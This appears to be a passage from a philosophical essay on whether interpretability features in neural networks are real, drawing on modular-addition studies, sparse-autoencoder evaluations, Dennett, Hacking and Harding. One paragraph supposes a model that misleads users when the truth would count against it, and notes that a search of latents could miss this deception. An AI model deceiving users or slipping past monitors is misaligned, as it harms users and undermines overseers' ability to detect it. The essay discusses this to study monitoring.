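This condition rules out explanations that merely fit the outputs, but it has two limitations. The complete record of the arithmetic matches every activation exactly, so it would always be chosen if faithfulness were the only test. The boundaries between layers also may not be the right places to compare an explanation with the network. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that the same computation can often be carried out in fewer or more layers, so depth is partly an accident of implementation. They instead require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component it covers does, to within a tolerance ε. Among the explanations that meet this standard, they prefer the least complex. The user chooses ε, and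 this choice can greatly affect which explanation is preferred.

### Dmitry's koan

The LessWrong post *Dmitry's Koan* is named after an objection its author kept raising at conferences: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." It describes two extremes. At one is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of which words have followed the previous two or three. This model is simple enough to run on a personal computer, yet it accounts for most of the improvement in loss (prediction error) between an untrained network and a large Llama model. At that precision, an explanation of Llama needs no features. At the other extreme, explaining the outputs exactly would mean accounting for every accident of training, including noise in the data, the random starting weights and individual memorised examples.

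A rule that counts whatever helps the network with text it has not seen would include too much. Suppose fans of an obscure story have posted a quotation from it a few dozen times. A circuit that stores the quotation would help with unseen text, because the quotation will probably appear there too. The rule would therefore make the circuit as much a part of the explanation as the network's representation of Paris.

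As with the cicadas, whether a circuit is indispensable depends on the question. We need the quotation circuit to explain why the model completes that quotation correctly, but not to explain how it handles English grammar. Once we have fixed the question and the level of precision, which explanations do well is a matter of fact, not taste. But two researchers who disagree about whether a circuit is real may just have different levels of precision in mind.

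The post also proposes a way to vary the precision in experiments. One randomly samples weight settings near those of the trained network whose loss is higher by a chosen amount. The author expects this to destroy memorised details first and leave the most general mechanisms intact. If a posit still explains the degraded network, it belongs to the coarser description as well as the finer one. A reader's comment on *Dmitry's Koan* suggests that a network's circuits might change abruptly in kind as the network becomes more complex. An explanation could then work best at one level of loss and worse above and below it, which would make loss a less natural scale for measuring how much we have understood.

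### A network that adds on a circle

The most favourable case for the test is a network that does one simple task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. It reached almost perfect accuracy on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The behaviour to be explained is the network's success on these unseen pairs.

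Nanda and colleagues' explanation places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and subtracting 113 takes care of itself because it is a full turn. The numbers can also go round the circle k times instead of once, which puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Here k is the frequency. For each of a few frequencies, the network computes as follows:

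1. Its embedding, the table that turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. The attention heads and neurons combine these by the trigonometric identities

 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of

 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

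 which has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

4. The network adds up the scores from the different frequencies and favours the candidate with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because one frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, their combined score is 5 for 17 and only about 1.4 for 25, because the other four waves don't all peak at 25.

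The evidence comes from the weights, the activations and interventions. Only six of 56 possible frequencies are substantially present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of the weights from the 512 neurons to the output. The neurons' activations along these directions follow the predicted functions of a + b, which explain more than 90% of the variance in each case. For 433 of the neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

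Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

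Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once improved the network's performance.

The obvious alternative to the circle is a lookup table with 12,769 entries. The table gives the same answers as the network, but it does not match the network's intermediate activations. It also leaves the network's success on each of nearly 9,000 unseen pairs as a separate fact, whereas the circle explains them all together. An explanation that used other frequencies would fail because the researchers could remove those frequencies without hurting the network's performance.

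Step 5 has a mixed result. The individual sine and cosine directions are partly conventional. We could measure every angle from a different starting point on the circle, which would rotate each pair of directions within its plane and leave the explanation as good as before. This is like replacing metres with feet. The choice of frequencies is not conventional, and the frequencies also helped to explain something beyond the original explanandum. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the removal increased the loss by a steadily growing amount, while performance on the unseen pairs remained poor. So the network built most of the mechanism well before its sudden improvement, which came as it lost what it had memorised.

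When the researchers replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The five frequencies therefore explain why the network answers correctly, but not why it is slightly less confident in the right answer than the idealised algorithm. To explain the network's exact loss, we would also need some of the residue that the five frequencies leave out.

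### Which parts of the explanation survived

The claim that the network uses these frequencies has held up better than the account of how it combines them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that similar networks learn one of two algorithms, or sometimes both at once. One, the "Clock", is the algorithm described above. The other, the "Pizza", uses the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint depends on a + b, but the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, so the signal is weak when they are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to whether the attention heads can learn where to attend or must attend to everything equally.

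McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders on division by smaller numbers. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This method can't be used directly for 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. Instead, each neuron responds to a loose group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and only the correct answer belongs to the right group at every frequency. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for networks with and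 without attention and for a wide range of moduli. Their explanation is therefore better than the original in scope and fruitfulness.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that there were never two algorithms. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the attention heads do not supply the neurons with the products of sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues thought they did.

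The rival accounts still share the circle, a small number of frequencies in networks of this kind, and output scores that peak when c equals a + b. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found the circular arrangement. The circle has the best claim to be indispensable, since nobody has produced a comparably good explanation without it. The case resembles Baker's fallback position on numbers, that every adequate explanation needs some mathematical objects, even if it doesn't need any particular ones. But the accounts here share something more specific, which supports a more specific posit.

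Multiplication modulo a prime shows how the criterion can also wrongly reject a representation. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it seemed to need all the frequencies at once, which suggested a different and much less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to looking for the wrong frequencies. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, from the first to the sixth, leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers from 1 to 6. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5, the remainder of 2 × 6 = 12. Multiplying the numbers is the same as adding their positions in this list. Once the paper arranges the inputs in such an order, a few frequencies suffice again. Someone comparing only the earlier explanations would have wrongly concluded that a sparse set of frequencies couldn't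 help explain multiplication.

### When simple probes do as well

Features in language models have a weaker record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, describe two large comparisons between SAE latents and simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained simple probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, and on the latents of an SAE for that model. The latents gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, some were mislabelled, or one answer was much more common than the other. Wu and colleagues (2025) used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to test how well different methods detect 500 concepts in texts written for the purpose. Four simple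 methods beat the SAE, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

The results are less surprising given that an SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents cannot contain information that the vector lacks. The imperfect reconstruction suggests that they lose some. A probe on the original activations therefore has at least as much information available to it.

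This does not directly make the latents dispensable, because the classification tasks measure how well someone can tell from the activations whether a text is about basketball, while the indispensability test concerns why the network produces its output. A probe can succeed at classification by reading information that the network never uses. Similarly, a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas better than any calculation from the motions of its molecules, but we still need the molecules to explain why heating the gas raises its pressure.

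The results do count against the latents, though less directly. If latents were the variables the model computes with, they should often closely match the concepts in these tasks, and a classifier that used them should need fewer examples and cope better with wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for these benefits and didn't find them. The model's variables may not match the concepts people choose for classification tasks, but then the latents lose some of the support they get from having names people understand.

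Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are valuable for finding concepts the researcher has not specified. In the tasks where SAEs do worse, the researcher supplies the concept in advance. One team trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and searched its latents for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a headline. Another used closely related methods to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. A probe cannot discover concepts in this way, because the researcher must choose which concept to train it to detect.

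This is a good reason to keep using SAEs, but it doesn't show that latents are indispensable to explanation. Once a latent has suggested that headlines about protest attract readers, a researcher can count such headlines by other means. The latent is then no longer needed, which is a sign of bookkeeping. The explanation is also about readers and includes no facts about the inside of a network. The study of addition and poetry is more relevant, because its latents are meant to explain what the model writes.

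A fair test would compare explanations of a particular output. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, Templeton and colleagues' explanation of the answer "Sacramento" includes latents for California and the Lakers. One rival explanation could replace these latents with directions that probes find for the same concepts, and another could use no intermediate concepts. If the probe directions predicted the effects of interventions just as well, those latents would be dispensable, but explaining the answer might still require the model to have some internal variable for California.

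## If the weights determine everything, are features dispensable?

There is also a way to derive "Sacramento" without any variable for California, which is to do the arithmetic. A model's weights and its prompt together fix the probability of every possible next token, and anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate these probabilities without knowing what any direction means. This suggests a general argument against features:

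1. The weights and the input fix the output exactly.
2. So for any explanation that names a feature, there is a derivation of the same output that names only weights, activations and arithmetical operations.
3. A posit is dispensable if we can remove it from an explanation without losing anything of value.
4. So features are dispensable.

The first two steps are correct. Field had to rewrite physics to do without numbers, and critics doubt that he could have finished, but here the rewritten version already exists as the running program. It is also more accurate than any explanation in terms of latents. Its length is a weak objection by itself, because a computer can run it in a fraction of a second. For Gemma-2-9B, it takes roughly 18 billion operations per token, about one multiplication and one addition for each of the 9 billion weights. The argument therefore depends on whether the arithmetic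 lacks something an explanation should provide.

### A square peg and a round hole

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Hilary Putnam describes a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide and a board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square one inch wide. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could derive this from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board by calculating what happens on every path the peg could take. Putnam thought this derivation was either no explanation or a terrible one. A good explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg's face, about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for a one-inch circle.

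The geometrical explanation also covers pegs of steel or oak. We would have to redo the particle derivation for each material, and we would never learn from it that the material makes no difference as long as it is rigid. Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the particle derivation does explain, and in more depth, while the geometry covers more cases, and that science has no general rule for preferring one to the other. Even if he is right, the peg's shape isn't dispensable, because we need it to explain why *every* rigid peg of this size sticks, and not only why this one did.

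Putnam's example shows that a short high-level explanation can be better than a complete low-level derivation, but not that explanations in terms of latents are good ones. We can calculate v·x for the bridge direction from the arithmetic, much as we could calculate the peg's shape from its particles. But we can also calculate v·x for a direction chosen at random. A defender of the bridge feature has to say why the bridge direction is explanatory, as the peg's shape is, when the random one isn't.

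Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a partial answer. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about and leaving out what makes no difference. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the proportional cause is that the triangle was red.

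The exact activation vector on the Kobe Bryant prompt is like scarlet, because many slightly different vectors would have led to the same answer. If Sonnet outputs "Sacramento" whenever a California variable is high, and another capital when a different state replaces California, then the California variable is the proportional cause and the exact vector is too specific. The network that adds on a circle comes close to this ideal of proportionality, because its loss barely changed when formulas replaced the activations of most of its neurons.

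Proportionality is not sufficient, however. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin, "red or tickled" fits the effect better than "red" does. We could likewise collect all the activation vectors that lead to "Sacramento" and call membership in this collection a feature. This feature would be perfectly proportional to the answer but would explain nothing, because the collection has no description shorter than a list of its members.

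### Dennett's frames

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern is real if there is some way to describe the data more efficiently than listing it in full. His example, which *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) retells, is a set of six frames, each made of 900 black or white dots. No two are alike, but Dennett made them all by adding different amounts of noise to the same design of five evenly spaced black bars. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, and if no description is shorter than that, the frame is random.

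Suppose we send the rule "five black bars" and then correct the dots that break it. Picking out one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, or 10 in practice. If the rule costs r bits and there are k exceptions, the message has this length:

r + 10k

This way of coding takes fewer than 900 bits only if the number of exceptions, k, is less than (900 − r)/10, where r is the length of the rule in bits. Even if the rule took no bits, the code would save nothing once exceptions reached 90, or one dot in every ten.

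Yet people can still make out the bars when a quarter of the dots are wrong. A better code accounts for this. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a numbered list of all the possible sets of k dots, and the sender transmits the number of the right set. The costs of the exceptions, in bits, are roughly:

| Wrong dots | Naming each dot | Naming the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 | 70 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | 418 |
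| 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 725 |
| 300 (33%) | 3,000 | 821 |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 895 |

The sender also has to transmit the rule and the number of exceptions. At 50% noise, these few extra bits cancel the saving, so no pattern of bars remains. At lower noise levels, the pattern can still exist with more than 90 exceptions, because that limit comes from the simple code and Dennett requires only that some shorter description exist.

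A pattern can therefore be real even if the data often depart from it and the complete list of dots is always more accurate. Dennett also accepts that two people may describe the same frame with different patterns, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. His test excludes the arbitrary collection of vectors that lead to "Sacramento", unless someone finds a short description that covers them.

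### From short descriptions to existence

The philosopher of physics David Wallace turned this idea into a general criterion of existence, which he calls Dennett's criterion. *The Classical Stance* (Mulder 2024) quotes it in full. Under this criterion, a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, above all for explaining and predicting. James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a similar view in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases not yet observed, and to describe something more efficiently than a complete list would. They also add a condition close to indispensability, that there must be some aspect of the thing we could not keep track of without the pattern.

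Mulder argues that the criterion rests on philosophical assumptions that Wallace should make explicit, including the assumption that usefulness can decide which patterns are real. Wallace uses the criterion to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment, the state after a measurement is a sum of two parts, one with a cat awake and one with the cat asleep, and Wallace says that both cats exist. But we can write the same state as a different sum whose parts don't resemble cats, just as we can rotate the axes of a network's activations without changing its output. Contact with the environment singles out the first sum by suppressing interference between its parts. Mulder replies that a physically special description is not automatically the description of what exists. Wallace needs his criterion to justify the step from one to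 the other. He says that science uses the same principle everywhere, but he does not defend it in detail.

A sceptic about latents could say much the same. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes features and circuits as simplified stand-ins for the model, and warns that abstractions that seem to be the model's own often come from the person explaining it. The warning is fair if "useful" means easy for people to read, but it has less force if "useful" means able to explain and predict. Once we have chosen a question, we can't decide whether an explanation in terms of California predicts what the model will do on new prompts.

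### How much a description in features leaves out

We can also use Dennett's frames to think about the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The dictionary is the rule, and the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild is the list of exceptions. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. To estimate the description lengths, take a layer of, say, 4,096 neurons with 16 bits for each activation, or 65,536 bits in all. Naming one latent out of 34 million takes about 25 bits, so naming 300 active latents takes about 7,500, not counting their strengths. This description is far shorter but only approximate. To make it exact, we would have to send the error as well. Reducing the variance of a number to 35% saves less than one of its 16 bits, so the saving over the whole layer is about 3,100 bits, less than the 7,500 needed to name the latents.

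So on this rough estimate, which ignores the size of the dictionary, an SAE does not shorten an exact description of the activations. A better code might shorten it, as one did with the dots. More importantly, explaining why a model outputs "Sacramento" does not require the exact activations. The SAE's errors matter if they change what the model does.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Such a model is still capable, so the latents preserve a good deal, but they leave out much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a weaker model.

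Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this error largely does not behave like random noise. A linear function of the original activation vector predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that the function could not predict seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might still learn. If so, enlarging the dictionary will recover only some of what is missing.

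Explanations of whole computations have larger gaps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, built from sparse latents, and then graph how strongly the active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which correspond to corrected dots and supply whatever the substitute got wrong at each layer and token. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but it does not explain the values of the error nodes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain them either.

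Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgment, and they didn't draw the prompts at random, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of Haiku these latents could explain in general. But for most of the prompts they tried, nobody yet has the kind of explanation that the indispensability test requires, so no latent can pass the test on those prompts yet.

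In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that finding more circuits would not be enough to close the gap. Kelly starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Describing a language model as a pattern matcher or a next-word predictor covers only the computational level. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. The complete arithmetic, by contrast, includes every operation but doesn't show which ones together make up a step. Kelly borrows the term "deflationary fallacy" for the assumption that if we *can* describe a system at a lower level, we should describe it only at that level. The dispensability argument relies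 on this assumption to get from its second step to its conclusion.

But Kelly thinks explanations by circuits are too local. A catalogue of circuits would not explain how they combine to produce the behaviour of the whole model, just as a full list of an engine's parts would not be a theory of the engine. Kelly wants a "middle-level" theory and proposes that language models are systems of representational compression, which preserve the statistical structure of their training text but not the links between a statement and the evidence for it. This is a persuasive argument that there is an algorithmic level to describe, but it helps much less in choosing the units of the description, since someone could accept all of it and still doubt that Sonnet has a California variable.

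### The queen that comes out early

Sometimes the best high-level explanation cites something that we could not find at the lower level. In *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978), Dennett recalls how the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The habit resulted from the way the program's rules worked together.

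The habit does well on the indispensability test. We could explain why the program loses time in each opening by tracing its calculations move by move, but then it would look like a coincidence that so many games go wrong in the same way. The habit explains what the games have in common and predicts what will happen in new ones. An arbitrary substitute, such as a tendency to move bishops, would predict the wrong moves. This gives us good reason to believe that the program really has the habit, but not that any component stores it.

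This is a problem for a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent *everything* they compute with as directions, so that a long enough dictionary would describe the whole computation. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way. Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones, which consist in how a system is disposed to act. A chess program could store a rule for how knights move and look it up when needed. But something has to apply the rule, and if applying a rule always required looking up another one, the program would never move. At some point, the program must be built to act correctly without looking up a rule.

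DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero illustrates how much knowledge can be tacit. It chooses moves using a network that evaluates positions and a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of how thousands of continuations turned out, some variable will record the preference, but nothing in the program may represent the reason. A language model doesn't run AlphaZero's search, so the example shows what is possible but isn't evidence about Sonnet. Still, it weakens Templeton and colleagues' inference that, because some London boroughs were missing from their dictionary, there were features they had yet to find. The model could produce some of the names without having a separate direction for each borough.

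### Patterns in the text or in the network?

Linguists and philosophers had a similar dispute about grammar in 2026. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models have learned a good deal of grammatical structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned the correct verb the higher probability in all but a few sentences of this kind. Futrell and Mahowald regard notions such as "subject" and "agreement" as real patterns. Even if neither people nor models have these notions built in, we can use them to describe and predict what speakers and models do much more briefly than we could with a record of neural activity.

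Raphaël Millière, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, agrees but thinks this claims too little. Many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, whereas a grammar traditionally also specifies how to build a sentence's structure step by step. Millière wants to know which algorithm the model carries out. To test whether some part of the activations encodes the subject's number, researchers can copy that part from a run on a sentence with a singular subject into a run on one with a plural subject, and check whether the verb changes as it would if the model used the algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. Algorithms that pass would form a special class of real patterns, which would exclude the chess program's habit because no step in the program uses the habit.

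Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman, in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, ask whether the patterns are in the sentences that people and models produce or in the processes that produce them. They also question the comparison with Dennett's other well-known example, the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and larger shapes emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. The simple, exact rules are at the bottom and the complicated patterns are above them. If language is like this, the rules of formal grammar could be the underlying reality and the statistics of usage the pattern that emerges from it, which is the reverse of Futrell and Mahowald's view.

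In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Most of us believe the moon is not made of cheese, even if we have never thought about it, and there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to people still helps predict what they will say and do. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a pattern can be real and explanatory without matching any single mechanism. They share Millière's interest in looking for algorithms but are less confident that the answers will be clean, partly because an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

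Their reply makes a good case that grammar is real. But if "subject" is real in the way that the belief about the moon is, its success in predicting a model's sentences is no evidence either way about whether the model has a subject variable. Nefdt and Ladyman's question therefore has to come before the indispensability test. Someone who wants to establish a variable inside the network has to choose an explanandum that is also inside it, such as what happens to the verb when some of the activations change. An explanandum that includes only sentences can at most establish a pattern in those sentences, or a disposition of the whole model to produce them.

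The same applies to the company that wants to monitor its model for deception. If the best explanation of thousands of conversations is that the model misleads users when the truth would count against it, and no shorter or more accurate account leaves this out, the company would have good reason to believe that its model is deceptive. It would not yet have reason to believe that there is a direction v for the alarm to measure, because the deception, like the queen's early moves, might not be represented separately inside the model. A search through every latent in a dictionary could then find nothing suspicious, and the company would have to look for the deception in the model's behavior.

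## Does being able to manipulate a feature show that it exists?

Templeton and colleagues made Sonnet call itself the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one latent, and they did not need a theory of how Sonnet works to do it. Many people find this more convincing evidence that a feature exists than a comparison of explanations, and some philosophers of science would agree. They hold that we should believe in an unobservable thing once we can use it to make something else happen, even if our theories about it are unsettled.

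### Spraying electrons

Philosophers call this view entity realism. Ian Hacking defended it in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), where he recalls a friend's account of an experiment to find free quarks, which would carry a fraction of an electron's charge. The experimenters gradually changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. This made Hacking a realist about electrons, because he thought anything you can spray must be real.

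The story gave Hacking no reason to believe in free quarks, which the physicists were only looking for. He thought people can experiment *on* a supposed entity without committing themselves to its existence. They commit themselves when they build equipment that relies on the entity's causal properties to investigate something else. His main example was an electron gun at Stanford, which physicists used to test whether the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. Its designers needed to know a few things about how electrons behave, but they could disagree about the deeper theory. Entity realism therefore avoids ranking whole theories by simplicity and explanatory power, which is the hardest part of the indispensability test.

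Features look like good candidates for this treatment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both to explain what they can observe. Programmers can also set an activation more exactly than physicists can set an electron's state.

The usual objection is that people always manipulate things under some description, and the description may be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists obtained metals by heating certain powders with charcoal, which they described as moving phlogiston from the charcoal into the powder. The procedure worked reliably, but the charcoal was removing oxygen from the powder. Axel Gelfert's *Manipulative Success and the Unreal* (2003) makes this objection with cases from solid-state physics. Engineers control the movement of "holes" in semiconductors, and transistors depend on them, yet a hole is a place where an electron is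 missing. Hacking could answer that something real was responding in both cases. That seems right, but then manipulation shows only that something is there, and we need a theory to identify it.

Changing a neural network's output by manipulating a feature is not enough even to show that the feature exists, because adding a large enough multiple of almost any vector to the activations will change what the model writes. Hacking's electron gun is more like an intervention in which the researcher changes one part of the computation and this has the specific effect she predicted on another part.

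### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns philosophical theories of representation into testable conditions. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

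Suppose that we suspect a direction v of encoding whether the subject of a sentence is plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the dot product v·x is 3, and after "The key to the cabinet" it is −3. We could test the three conditions as follows:

1. **Information.** Train a probe on many sentences and check that it can tell singular from plural subjects in sentences it has not seen.
2. **Use.** Remove the information by replacing x with x − (v·x)v, which sets the dot product to 0. If the model was using it, its preference for "are" over "is" should weaken.
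3. **Misrepresentation.** Patch in the value from the other sentence by replacing x with x − 6v, which sets the dot product to −3. The model should now continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", as if it had read "key".

The third condition responds to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse sometimes causes in poor light. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be "dog, or horse in poor light", and it could never misrepresent anything. Some theories respond by tying content to function, and the patching test follows them by checking whether later layers use the altered activations as a sign of a singular subject.

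*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that the misrepresentation condition is redundant when the question is whether a model has something like beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the condition, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting a property is enough to explain why a system succeeds or fails. It also objects that Harding ties representation to particular tasks, because if a state represents number for one task but not for another, we can say less about the model in general and our explanations suffer. Even if the misrepresentation condition is unnecessary, the patching test is the most demanding of the three experiments, because it predicts a particular mistake and not just worse performance.

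### Readable does not mean used

BERT is a language model that predicts missing words. According to Joshi and colleagues, a simple probe on its activations can identify a word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested whether BERT relies on such information by deleting it and measuring how well the model still predicted words. The paper found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

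To delete a property, they trained a probe, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this with new probes until none worked. Williams and colleagues report Harding's criticism that this procedure cannot distinguish the property from others correlated with it. The procedure can also badly damage the model's performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with two newer methods. In one comparison, BERT scored 57 on the word-prediction task before any intervention. The older procedure reduced the score to 17 when it targeted a linguistic property, and to 9 when it removed random directions. The newer methods left the score at 57 when they removed random directions, and lowered it to 45 and 48 when they removed the property.

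So BERT did use that property, and the older method could not show it. Joshi and colleagues describe the effect of removing part-of-speech information as minimal. This is a stronger claim than the lack of correlation, and it depends more heavily on the method of removal. The lack of correlation is enough to show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model uses a property.

Removing a component can also mislead, because it may do little or no harm even when the network normally relies on that component. Wang and colleagues (2023), who found the circuit GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects, reported backup attention heads that partly compensate when researchers disable the main ones. Disabling the main heads therefore does less harm than one would expect from their large contribution in the intact network. The indispensability test involves removing a posit from an explanation,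 not a part from the network, and an explanation of the intact network would be worse without the main heads.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. It has three hidden neurons. The first, h₁, copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is connected to the output but is always 0. The third, h₃, copies the input and passes it on, so it does all the work. If the output is 2h₂ + h₃, we get:

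| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₁ and h₂ both replaced by their values for input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

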